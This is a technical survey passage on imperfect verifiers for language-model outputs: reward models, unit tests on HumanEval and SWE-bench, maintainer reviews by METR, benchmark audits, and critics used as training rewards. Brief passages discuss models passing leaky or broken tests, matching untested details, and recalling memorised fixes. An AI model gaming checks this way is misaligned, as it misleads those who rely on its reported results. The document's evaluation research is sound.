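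When answers are simply right or wrong, a concave curve also rules out overoptimisation, because best-of-n accuracy on a question never falls as n grows. Huang and colleagues saw accuracy on GSM8K fall with the OASST reward model, so some of those questions must have had non-concave curves. On such a question, the answers with the highest scores are wrong more often than those scored just below them. The five calendar patches are an extreme case because the top-scored patch is wrong. If the agent kept producing the five patches equally often, best-of-n accuracy would tend to zero as n grew.

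### Why small budgets do not predict large ones

Suppose a team knows the exact accuracy of rejection sampling at every average budget up to B draws. Each budget corresponds to one verifier threshold, so the team can work out the ROC curve down to some false positive rate F(B). It can't work out the curve below that rate, so it can't determine the limit that accuracy approaches as the budget grows, which depends on the curve at the origin.

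The proof completes the missing part of the curve in two ways, both consistent with everything the team has measured. If the curve drops to zero to the left of F(B), the highest scores all belong to wrong answers, and accuracy falls to 0 as n grows. If the curve instead stays level all the way to the vertical axis, some correct answers score higher than every wrong one, and accuracy rises to 100 percent.

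A sudden drop to zero may seem implausible, and assuming a concave curve rules it out. Even under that assumption, if accuracy is still rising at B, it may stop rising there or go on to reach 100 percent. For example, the recogniser was measured up to an average of four draws, where its accuracy is 47 percent. The known part of its curve ends at F = 0.17 and T = 0.58. A straight line from there to the origin is a valid concave continuation, and it keeps accuracy at 47 percent however many more draws are made. Continuing the curve in its current direction is also valid, and it takes accuracy to 100 percent.

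Best-of-n accuracy depends on the entire curve at any n, but at small n it depends very little on the far left. Changing the curve only between F = 0 and F = δ changes the accuracy by at most (1 − p)nδ. With p = 0.2, δ = 1/8,000 and n no larger than 100, that is at most one percentage point. So if one in 8,000 wrong answers outscores every correct answer, best-of-100 accuracy falls by at most a point, even though accuracy approaches zero as n grows.

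Even with a concave curve, best-of-n accuracy can also look flat and then rise at larger n. The filter's best-of-n accuracy is nearly constant at 33 percent from n = 8. If one in 2,000 correct answers scored above every wrong answer, accuracy would be about 34 percent at n = 100, but it would reach 90 percent at roughly 19,000 samples and keep rising towards 100.

These are worst cases, and many real curves may continue smoothly. The result shows only that accuracy at small budgets isn't enough to rule out a later collapse or rise.

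The alternative is to measure accuracy up to the largest n one intends to use. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) calculates what is needed for a band of half-width ε that, with 95 percent probability, contains the true best-of-n accuracy at every n up to K. Part of the requirement, ignoring constants and logarithms, is to generate K/ε answers to rule out rare answers with very high scores, like those in the proof above. If such answers turn up with probability 3ε/K per draw, a fraction of about 3ε of all samples of size K contain one, which can shift the accuracy at K by more than the width of the band. For ε = 1/32, K/ε is about 2,000 answers when K = 64 and about 33,000 when K = 1,024.

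The total is higher because the audit must also account for ordinary sampling noise. For 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, 64 answers per question, or 6,400 in all, give an unbiased estimate of the whole curve. Certifying the curve to within 1/32 with standard binomial intervals takes 192,000 answers. At 64 draws, about three quarters of the variance in whether the selected answer is correct lies between questions. Sarkar and Baichoo kept this variance out of their estimate by sampling every question in each round, and certified the curve with 79,133 answers. They also tested bootstrap bands, a common shortcut that resamples the answers already drawn. Bands with a nominal error rate of 5 percent missed the true curve in 58 of 925 runs, or 6.3 percent.

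### The GSM8K and MATH500 experiments

Dorner and colleagues tested their formulas with open Qwen3 and Llama models. For each of a small set of GSM8K questions, they sampled 1,000 answers from a generator such as Qwen3-1.7B or Llama-3.2-3B. Other models, or sometimes the generator itself, reasoned through each answer and graded it from 0 to 10. In some runs, they averaged five gradings to get a finer score. They estimated each verifier's ROC curve from these answers, used it to predict the accuracy of both selection methods, and compared the predictions with the accuracy in simulations.

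The predictions fitted closely, with errors below one percentage point on one question where Llama-3.2-3B was the generator. The researchers used the same 1,000 answers to estimate the ROC curve and to simulate selection, which weakens this confirmation because the formulas follow from the curve by algebra. The comparison is still a useful check on the theory's assumption of continuous scores, since the verifiers produced coarse scores with many ties. The researchers also proved that the results hold for tied scores if straight lines connect the points of the ROC curve.

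Another question illustrates the problem with extrapolating from small n. With Qwen3-1.7B as the generator, best-of-n accuracy was almost the same for all the verifiers up to n = 3 but differed between them at larger n.

The theorems cover one question at a time, so complete test sets are a more demanding test. Qwen3-1.7B generated answers to all the GSM8K test questions and to MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B verified them. If rejection sampling accepted no answer within 25 draws, the question counted as wrong. It still beat best-of-n at the same average number of draws on both sets, though the gap closed as budgets grew. On GSM8K, the two verifiers performed equally well at small budgets but differed clearly at larger ones.

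The theory requires each output to be either correct or incorrect, so it doesn't cover graded gold scores like those in Gao and colleagues' experiments. It also assumes independent draws with a constant p, which excludes an agent that reads the error message from a failed attempt before trying again.

### From one question to many

On a benchmark, p varies from question to question. Suppose p is 0.5 on half of the questions and 0.05 on the others, with T = 0.95 and F = 0.05 on all of them. Rejection sampling is then right 95 percent of the time on the easier half and 50 percent on the harder half, or 72.5 percent overall. Putting the average p of 0.275 into the formula gives 88 percent. When T and F are constant and T is above F, using the average p always overstates accuracy.

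*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* extends the analysis to tasks that differ in difficulty and in the verifier's error rates. Its basic selector draws n answers, submits a random one of those the verifier accepts, and fails if there are none. On one task, the success rate is the accuracy formula above multiplied by the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer:

success rate = Tp / (Tp + F(1 − p)) × (1 − (1 − Tp − F(1 − p))ⁿ)

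The overall success rate is the average over tasks, and p, T and F can vary together across those tasks. The average approaches its ceiling exponentially fast if F stays above some minimum on every task, but may approach it much more slowly if F is close to zero on some tasks.

Tasks vary widely in difficulty. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27 percent of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer for 96 percent of them. The actual figure is 61 percent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Judges' error rates also vary with difficulty, so using one pair of error rates for all tasks biases the forecast. Even AUC changes slightly, from 0.79 when pooled across tasks to 0.75 within tasks on one set of software issues.

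The slope limit is simple when scores are coarse and the system submits the highest-scoring answer. As n grows, the success rate on a task approaches the share of top-scoring answers that are correct. If a judge gives 10 out of 10 to 30 percent of correct answers and 6 percent of wrong ones, the slope is 5, and at p = 0.2 the success rate approaches 56 percent. The distribution of grades below 10 does not affect this limit.

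Taking a majority vote over repeated calls to the judge can lower the ceiling. Suppose that on each call a judge accepts any correct answer with probability 0.9, accepts a tenth of the wrong answers with probability 0.6 each, and always rejects the rest. A single call then has T = 0.9 and F = 0.06, and at p = 0.2 the ceiling is 79 percent. As the number of calls grows, T approaches 1 and F approaches 0.10, so the ceiling drops toward 71 percent. In general, voting lowers the ceiling if it multiplies F by more than it multiplies T. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, LLM judges met this condition on MATH500, where a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight judges, but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

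The paper estimates all these quantities from a pilot, typically with 8 to 64 labelled attempts per task. Its forecasts are more accurate than a fitted power law when false acceptances cap success, but not when the system submits the top-scoring answer. The second result is unsurprising because a small pilot contains few of the very high scores that decide the outcome at large n.

### Reward models on hard problems

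The slope limit matters most on hard questions, where p is small and the verifier has to be very selective. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) examined stored reward-model scores for Llama-3.1-8B's answers to such questions. On GPQA problems that the model solved less than 20 percent of the time, nine reward models had AUCs between 0.44 and 0.52, about as good as guessing. On equally hard MATH500 problems, only a Qwen process reward model, which scores the individual steps of a solution, was clearly informative, with an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.60 for the next best model.

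Bae also set thresholds intended to let through 1 or 5 percent of wrong answers, this time on problems that the model solved less than 30 percent of the time. The average pass rate on these problems was 13 percent for MATH500 and 12 percent for GPQA. The table compares the accuracy that the formula gives at these averages with the accuracy calculated from the shares of problems on which the system accepted a correct or a wrong answer.

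| Problems and reward model | Wrong answers accepted (F) | Correct answers accepted (T) | Accuracy from formula | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Qwen | 1% | 15% | 69% | 70% |
| MATH500, Qwen | 5% | 54% | 62% | 64% |
| MATH500, InternLM2 | 1.2% | 2% | 20% | 19% |
| MATH500, InternLM2 | 5% | 7% | 17% | 20% |
| GPQA, ArmorRM | 1% | 3% | 29% | 24% |
| GPQA, ArmorRM | 5% | 5% | 12% | 11% |
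| GPQA, Qwen | 1% | 2% | 21% | 13% |
| GPQA, Qwen | 5% | 3% | 8% | 9% |

The agreement is good given that the formula applies to single questions and the inputs are rounded averages. The largest discrepancy is on GPQA with the Qwen model, where correct acceptances occurred on only 0.3 percent of 414 problems, or about one problem.

Only the Qwen model on MATH500 made accepted answers much more reliable than unselected ones, but at the 1 percent threshold it rejected 85 percent of correct answers. As a result, a system with two attempts per problem solved 3.5 percent of the problems, whereas it would have solved 25.6 percent with a perfect verifier. On GPQA, accepted answers at the 5 percent threshold were no more likely to be correct than answers picked at random.

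The model that wrote these answers has 8 billion parameters. A stronger model would find many of the same problems easy, which would raise p, but the verifier would still need a very low false positive rate on the problems that model found hard.

False acceptances do far more damage than false rejections. Bae simulated both on MATH problems with Pythia-1.4B, a small model that solves 1.3 percent of them per attempt. The simulated system had an average of 16 attempts per problem and stopped working on a problem once the verifier accepted an answer. It used a related model's past results to choose which problems to try next. With a perfect verifier, choosing problems this way raised the share solved by 11.1 percentage points compared with trying the unsolved problems in turn. The gain was 12.1 points when the verifier rejected 20 percent of correct answers, but it fell to 6.7 points when the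 verifier accepted 2 percent of wrong answers and to 0.6 when it accepted 5 percent. At a 5 percent false acceptance rate and the average pass rate, nearly four out of five accepted answers are wrong, and the system permanently stops working on those problems.

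## Unit tests as verifiers on HumanEval and SWE-bench

Bae's simulation took the false acceptance rate as given. For a real test suite, the rate has to be measured, usually by running a more thorough suite on the programs that passed. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, did this for HumanEval and MBPP, two widely used sets of short programming exercises.

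### Resampling against the original tests

The few tests that come with each exercise served as the verifier. The gold label was the result on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many hidden tests to the original benchmarks. A false positive is a program that passes the original tests but fails the extended ones. The researchers used at least 200 programs per HumanEval task from each model, and 50 per MBPP task. They drew 1,000 per HumanEval task from Command Light, a weak model that often produced no passing program. The models date from 2024 or earlier and range from CodeGen and Vicuna 7B to Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o.

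Rejection sampling submits, in effect, a random choice from the model's passing programs. Its accuracy with an unlimited budget is therefore the share of passing programs that are correct, averaged over tasks. This share was lower for weaker models, and it rose almost linearly with a model's single-attempt accuracy. Hence no budget is large enough for the weak model to match a single call of the strong one if

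P(strong model is correct) > P(weak model is correct, given that its program passes)

If the strong model is right 90 percent of the time and 85 percent of the weak model's passing programs are correct, the weak model stays at least five points behind no matter how many programs it generates. Several of the weaker models could not match GPT-4o for this reason.

Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write fragile programs that slip through gaps in the tests. Their result doesn't require this, though. Even if the tests' error rates stay the same, accepted programs are less reliable when a model writes more wrong ones, as the accuracy formula of the previous section implies. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* looked at the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, and reports that it rises with the ability of the model on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and CodeContests,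 a set of competition problems. The two findings are compatible. Stronger models make mistakes that are harder to catch, but they make so few that their accepted programs are still the more reliable ones. (That analysis used samples that other groups had released, so it is a check on the 2024 pattern more than a test of the newest models.)

Much of the effect comes from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90 percent of the programs that passed the tests were correct. The differences between models were larger on these tasks.

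The extended tests also had faults. Stroebl and colleagues dropped 28 MBPP+ tasks on which every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones. The main cause was a bug in the code that compares outputs. They dropped another 29 MBPP+ tasks and 14 HumanEval+ tasks because some programs passed the extended tests but failed the original ones. This second exclusion removes the known cases in which the verifier rejects correct work, so the experiment measures almost only false acceptances.

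The researchers also read ten randomly chosen false positives. One program, meant to return the positive numbers in a list, also converted decimals to integers. The original tests missed this because they contained only integers. Others crashed on an empty list or were too slow for large inputs. Some cases are debatable because the exercises often don't specify how to handle unusual inputs. For one task, the extended tests require an empty list where some programs raise an error. For every model, false positives broke the prompts' style rules on naming, line length and comments more often than correct programs did.

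### The best number of attempts when mistakes cost something

Accuracy gives a wrong program the same score as no program, although a subtle bug that passes the tests may do more harm in practice than a visible failure. Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave a reward of 1 for submitting a correct program, subtracted a penalty for submitting a wrong one, and gave 0 if nothing passed within K attempts. They tried penalties of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8, shuffled each model's 200 stored programs per task 1,000 times, and averaged the rewards for every K up to 200.

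With a cost of 0, another attempt can't reduce the reward. With a cost of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models tested. Over the whole range of costs, the best limit was often below ten, and at a high enough cost it is zero, so the system does best not to try. At low costs, the best limit was much higher for the Code Llama and Command models, and the researchers couldn't find an intuitive reason for the difference.

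The best limit on attempts is low because easy tasks tend to drop out first, leaving mostly hard ones. In a simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, Stroebl and colleagues treat 58 percent of tasks as easy, with an 87 percent chance of a correct program per attempt, and the rest as hard, with a 13 percent chance. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These figures give the following chances that the system stops at a given attempt with a correct or a wrong program.

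| Attempt | Stops with a correct program | Stops with a wrong program | Cost at which the attempt breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 5.1 |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% | 0.6 |

After one attempt, 83 percent of the tasks still open are hard ones, and on those an accepted program is wrong 63 percent of the time. If a correct program earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, the best limit is two attempts. With a penalty of 2 or 4 points, one attempt is best, and with a penalty of 8, even the first attempt loses points on average. The break-even penalty levels off at 0.6 points, and below that, more attempts always help.

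Stroebl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established which of these penalties applies to real software. They also used tests written by people, whereas a deployed agent often has to write its own. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) checks whether agent-written tests accept correct patches and reject incorrect ones on 619 software tasks. Earlier benchmarks for generated tests required only that a test fail on the buggy program and pass on one reference patch. *SWEPatchTest* finds that a test suite can reject incorrect patches and still be an unreliable verifier. However, it counts a patch as correct if the patch passes the official tests, so any errors in those tests carry over into its results.

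### Stronger tests for SWE-bench

SWE-bench is closer to ordinary software work than HumanEval. Each problem starts from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that an open-source Python project has already resolved. The agent receives the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. Its patch must pass the tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it, without breaking tests that already passed. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 problems that software engineers screened in 2024. The tests that decide success come from the original pull request (the change a developer submitted for review). The developer wrote them to check one particular fix, so they may not reliably distinguish other correct fixes from incorrect ones.

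*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened these tests and applied them to patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents, which are much more capable than the models of 2024. A language model first wrote extra tests for the lines that the fix affects. The system then generated plausible but subtly wrong patches that still passed, and three language models voted on whether each was equivalent to the reference fix. Finally, the system added tests to reject the non-equivalent patches and relaxed tests that rejected equivalent ones.

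Of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, 2,184 (19.8 percent) failed the new ones. The top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent, moving it from first place to fifth. It lost 21 percent of its passing patches, while the runner-up, which had scored 77.4 percent, lost only 16 percent. So although weaker models had more false positives in 2024, when two agents have similar scores, the higher-scoring one does not necessarily have fewer. Harder problems don't bring better tests either, since the method found tests to strengthen about as often in a sample of 150 problems from SWE-bench Pro, a more difficult successor of which the best agent had solved only 45.9 percent.

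The number of false positives found depends on the search method. UTBoost, an earlier system that also added generated tests, strengthened the tests for 10 of the 500 problems and lowered the top agent's score by one point, whereas *SWE-ABS* strengthened the tests for half of the problems.

The 19.8 percent figure also depends on what counts as wrong. In one problem, the issue asks for the Django web framework to pass a database password through an environment variable. Environment variables have to be text, so the reference fix converts the password to text first. Twenty-five patches left out the conversion and passed because the original test used only a text password. Yu and colleagues added a test with non-text passwords and counted all 25 as incorrect. The failure is real, but their summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, and another reviewer could call the new test an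 unstated requirement. The figure includes many such judgments, and for some of the tests, language models voted on whether the underlying patches were equivalent.

### Test-passing patches under human review

Even a perfect test suite checks only behaviour. METR, which evaluates AI systems, has twice compared test results with the judgments of people who read the patches.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks, 15 from a JavaScript library called stdlib-js and 3 from the Python testing tool hypothesis. It passed the tests of the original human author in 38 percent of its runs, with a margin of 19 points either way. METR's own staff then reviewed one patch for each of 15 tasks and found none that the projects could merge without further work. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, so the gap is 38 percentage points if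 one uses all runs and 27 on the reviewed patches. The reviewers recorded every problem they saw:

| Problem | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, linting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

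The sample is tiny. Even if half of all test-passing patches were mergeable, four out of four would be rejected about one time in 16. METR didn't review human-written patches in the same way, so the study doesn't show how many of those would have failed. Both projects are large and have strict standards. In the LessWrong discussion of the study, *METR Research Update*, a reader asked for a repeat with another model, describing Claude 3.7 Sonnet as notorious for ignoring what users intend.

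METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) answers most of these objections. Four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified problems, written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had originally merged, without knowing which patches came from people. They accepted 68 percent of the human patches. METR treats the rejection of the rest as noise in the review and divides each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent, so a model with 34 percent acceptance gets an adjusted score of 50 percent.

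On average, the test-based scores were 24.2 percentage points above the adjusted maintainer scores and 34.9 points above the raw ones. These gaps imply that about 58 percent of the AI patches passed the tests, and that maintainers would have merged about 23 percent of all the AI patches, or about 39 percent of those that passed. The comparable figure for human patches was 68 percent.

METR gives a standard error of 2.7 points for the adjusted gap, but that excludes uncertainty in the baseline. With only 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be between 54 and 80 percent. Across that range, the adjusted gap would still be about 15 to 29 points. The gap was large in all three projects, though it varied from 18 points for scikit-learn and 23 for Sphinx to 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so it's unclear whether the project or the reviewer was stricter.

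The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection, which was that the patch did not solve the issue, that it broke other code, or that its quality was too low (for example, it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions). Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches had faults in core functionality. With Claude 4 Opus, many more patches passed the tests and failed only on code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved that quality. GPT-5 was clearly weaker on quality than the Anthropic models. Passing patches with faults in core functionality are false positives in Stroebl and colleagues' sense, since the code doesn't work. Better tests could catch these faults but would do little about verbose code.

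The difference matters for claims about how capable agents are. METR also estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds half of the time on tasks that take humans about 50 minutes if tests decide success, but only about 8 minutes if maintainers do. Newer models than these five have come out since, and the study doesn't show whether the gap has narrowed. It found some evidence that maintainer scores were rising more slowly than test scores, but not when the comparison included only models that were the best at the time of their release.

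### One round of review as a standard

A maintainer who requests changes normally gets a revised patch back, but neither study let the agent revise its patch. Whether this is fair depends on the question being asked.

Comparing test results with maintainers' verdicts on the same patches is a fair way to judge the tests, because a test suite evaluates each patch as it stands. The conditions of the 2026 review favoured the agents in some ways. METR removed leftover debugging files, told the maintainers that the patches had passed an automated grader, and asked them to ignore missing tests. In the 2025 study, missing or inadequate tests alone would have ruled out all four test-passing patches.

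One round of review is too harsh a test of the agents. Human developers usually revise a patch in response to comments, and the 47 human patches were the versions that the projects merged. The AI patches were first submissions from a basic set-up. The 2025 prompt told the agent to run the project's linting steps but didn't ask it to document the new code. METR expects that better prompting could solve many of the quality problems, and does not claim that the models are incapable of passing review.

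The maintainers' ratings of progress give an idea of how much a second round might change. They rated about 85 percent of the human patches as at least 80 percent of the way to being mergeable. Counting every patch that reached that mark as a success shrinks the raw gap between tests and maintainers from 34.9 to 23.8 points, so nearly mergeable patches account for about a third of the gap. In the 2025 study, METR estimated that repairing a test-passing patch would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the human authors had needed for the whole task. These were rough guesses by people who hadn't written the code. A better experiment would let the agent answer the comments and then measure the total human time per merged patch, which nobody has done for these problems.

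### Tests that reject correct patches

In its 2026 analysis, METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that fails the tests. To check this, the maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches on 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue.

An audit of the same benchmark found many more faulty tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and a further team checked every fault they reported. At least 59.4 percent of the problems had serious flaws in the tests or the description:

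| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests enforce details of implementation that the description leaves open | 35.5% |
| Tests check functions that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

In one problem from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called get_annotation. The problem description never mentions this name, so a correct patch that gives the function another name fails before any of its code runs. Another problem, from the algebra library SymPy, takes its tests from a pull request that resolved three issues, but its description covers only one of them. Models often fixed that issue but failed the tests for the other two.

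The 59.4 percent applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it picked because a strong model kept failing them, and bad tests are one reason for such failures. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark's 500. METR's figure of 1 in 27 instead measures how often a particular failing patch was valid. A patch can be wrong even if the problem's tests are unfair, and METR didn't choose its 31 patches at random. Even if agents had written sound patches for all 82 problems, and maintainers had merged 39 percent of those, the merge rate would rise by only 6 or 7 points, leaving most of METR's raw gap of 34.9 points.

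Unfair tests also change what a high score means. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve. One of them requires a parameter named edit_only, which the description doesn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2 noted in its reasoning that a later version of Django had introduced the parameter. OpenAI found that all the leading models it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions from memory. On such a problem, a model may pass because it has memorized the project's history, while a model that reasons correctly from the description alone fails.

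OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the flagged tasks to be broken (27.4 percent of the 731), and a separate panel of engineers, five to a task, judged 249 to be broken (34.1 percent). OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. The reviewers looked only at flagged tasks, so the audit would miss flaws that the filter overlooked. But people who know that a task has been flagged may be more likely to find fault with it.

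Some SWE-bench Pro tasks have tests that are too strict or prompts that omit requirements or mislead, which can lower scores. Others have tests that check too little, which can raise scores by letting incomplete fixes pass. The engineers named overly lenient tests as the main fault on 9.4 percent of all tasks, and the agents on 4.1 percent. The best pass rate on the public tasks had reached 80.3 percent, but only about 70 percent of tasks are sound. The top-scoring model must therefore have passed some broken tasks, either with an incomplete fix or by guessing what the tests require.

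Developers easily mistake such errors for model failures. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in its own benchmark's verifier, of which 24 rejected valid work and 2 accepted wrong work. The researchers had first blamed the model in all but one case. In one instance, three models produced identical currency figures that contradicted the reference answer, which contained a scale factor that the specification never defined.

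### What a critic learns from these labels

A critic trained on test results learns to predict whether a patch will pass the tests. Tests mislabel some patches, and the harm this does depends less on the number of errors than on whether the critic can predict them from its input.

Take the simplest case first. Suppose that a critic trained on perfect labels would give a patch a probability q of being correct. If the tests accept a share T of correct patches and F of wrong ones, whatever the patch looks like, a critic trained on their results learns

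score = F + (T − F)q

With T = 0.9 and F = 0.2, a patch with q = 0.5 scores 0.55, and one with q = 0.95 scores about 0.87. The scores are no longer calibrated, but as long as T exceeds F, they rank the patches in the same order, so best-of-n selects the same patch. Given enough data, such a critic can become more accurate than its own labels, because random errors have no pattern for it to learn.

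*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) studies reinforcement learning with unreliable test results. In the controlled experiments, the researchers flipped test results at random, with new flips each time a problem came up again. They note that these experiments don't represent persistent blind spots. In other runs, they used a model as the verifier during training to get a more realistic pattern of errors.

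Most errors in real test suites are persistent. The pylint tests, for example, reject every patch without a function called get_annotation, on every attempt. A critic trained on such labels can learn to favour patches that resemble the original fix. It would then rank a buggy patch with the expected function name above a correct patch without it. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes the same effect when the test result is the reward in training. If the tests reject only some of the reasonable patches, training favours those that happen to match details the task never specified.

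If the tests reject every reasonable patch, the labels for that task are all failures and don't show which patch is better. Such tasks can still raise the critic's AUC when patches from all tasks are pooled. Suppose that no patch passes the tests on 30 percent of tasks, and that half of all patches pass on the rest. A critic that gives one low score to every patch on the impossible tasks and one higher score to every other patch has a pooled AUC of 0.73 against the test results, but a within-task AUC of 0.5.

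Because the tests are weak, even a critic of this type that predicted their results perfectly would choose wrong patches as often as passing patches are wrong in general, about one time in five by the count of Yu and colleagues. Only a different gold label, such as stronger tests or a maintainer's verdict, would reveal these errors.

Some qualities of a patch are almost unrelated to whether it passes the tests. In METR's 2025 table, bad formatting and missing tests were each about as common among patches that passed as among those that failed, though the comparison is rough because only four patches passed. If this holds in general, training a critic on test results would not teach it to score well-documented patches higher, and selecting the patches it scores highest would not improve documentation.

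Some evidence suggests that persistent errors do limited damage in training, at least on simple tasks. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports a preregistered comparison of training on the original MBPP tests and on the additional MBPP+ tests. Both trained models improved over the base model, and the average effect of the weaker tests on held-out tasks stayed within bounds. The share of reward that went to wrong programs did not grow during training, as it would have if the model had learned to seek out gaps in the tests. However, MBPP exercises are only a few lines long, and a patch to a large project gives a model many more ways to pass the tests without solving the problem.

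## Two coding verifiers with equal selection gains and different training results

A verifier that picks well among an agent's attempts can still be a bad reward for training the agent. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared two verifiers, A and B, on SWE-bench Verified. Using A to pick attempts raised the success rate by 4.7 percentage points, and using B raised it by 4.5. In reinforcement learning, the agent improved smoothly with A as the reward, but training with B became unstable and eventually collapsed.

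A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's, and its calibration error (ECE) was about a third as large. Shum and colleagues concluded that selection gain alone is a poor guide to how useful a critic is as a reward, and that developers should also check AUC and calibration. This advice is sound but incomplete, because both measures can hide the same weakness that selection gain hides, depending on which attempts one compares.

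### From YES and NO to a score

The critic is a language model that reads the full record of the agent's work, then the patch, then a question asking whether the agent resolved the user's request. Training teaches it to answer with a single token, YES or NO. To score an attempt, the researchers look up the probabilities the model assigns to these two tokens and compute

score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

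If the model gives YES a probability of 0.60 and NO 0.20, with the rest spread over other tokens, the score is 0.75.

The labels come from the tests for each task's original fix. Shum and colleagues collected more than 400,000 records from two Qwen3-Coder models and Claude Sonnet 4, and about 100,000 of them were usable. They dropped tasks that no attempt had solved, because such tasks often have unfair tests or vague descriptions. This filter does not remove tasks whose tests reject only some of the correct patches.

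Critics A and B were each trained on 20,000 records. A's training data had two successes for every failure and came from several models and datasets. B's had one success for every four failures and came from a single dataset and a model other than the agent being tested. The final critic, SWE-RM, was trained on all 100,000 records.

### Why training uses every score

Best-of-n uses only which attempt scores highest, while reinforcement learning uses all the scores. In Shum and colleagues' set-up, the agent makes 16 attempts at each task. The algorithm subtracts the mean reward of those attempts from each attempt's reward, then divides by their standard deviation. Training makes attempts with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely.

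Suppose there are only four attempts, two of them correct, and two hypothetical critics that hand out the same four scores in a different order:

| Attempt | Critic 1: score | Critic 1: normalised reward | Critic 2: score | Critic 2: normalised reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | +1.13 | 0.9 | +1.13 |
| Correct | 0.8 | +0.85 | 0.1 | −1.13 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | −0.85 | 0.8 | +0.85 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | −1.13 | 0.2 | −0.85 |

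Both critics pick the same correct attempt, so their selection gains are equal. But Critic 1 rewards both correct attempts and penalises both wrong ones, while Critic 2's rewards for the correct attempts cancel out. On this task, Critic 1 has an AUC of 1 and Critic 2 has an AUC of 0.5.

A critic choosing among 32 attempts can misjudge most of them and still pick well, as long as it scores a correct one highest. Selection at large n depends mainly on the slope of the ROC curve near the origin, so a single selection gain at n = 32 is weak evidence of how well the critic ranks the other 31 attempts.

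For this reason, *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) measures the two abilities separately. It gives a verifier two to five programs written by the same model for the same problem, with exactly one fully correct program in each set. The share of correct top choices is a proxy for best-of-n performance. For reinforcement learning, the paper compares the verifier's whole ranking with the share of tests that each program passes. Learning from wrong verdicts as well as right ones improved top choices by a similar amount at every model size, but improved rankings more in larger models. Since the same training can affect the two measures differently, a difference like that between A and B is not surprising.

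### Similar AUCs and very different picks

The same problem appears in reverse when Shum and colleagues compare SWE-RM with older critics, because the AUCs are similar but the picks differ. The table covers 32 attempts at each of the 500 tasks by Qwen3-Coder-Flash and by the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max. The context limit is how much text a critic can read at once.

| Critic | Context limit (tokens) | AUC, Flash | Picks that succeed, Flash | AUC, Max | Picks that succeed, Max |
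|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (single attempt) | | | 51.6% | | 67.0% |
| SWE-Gym | 32,000 | 0.776 | 51.2% | 0.752 | 65.4% |
| DeepSWE | 76,000 | 0.758 | 53.2% | 0.740 | 66.2% |
| SWE-RM | 256,000 | 0.783 | 62.0% | 0.768 | 74.6% |

On Flash, the SWE-Gym critic's AUC is only 0.007 below SWE-RM's, but its picks succeed 10.8 points less often. They also succeed 0.4 points less often than a single attempt, but that is only two tasks out of 500, so it is safer to say the critic gained nothing. For both agents, DeepSWE has a lower AUC than SWE-Gym but picks better. On Max, neither of these older critics beats a single attempt.

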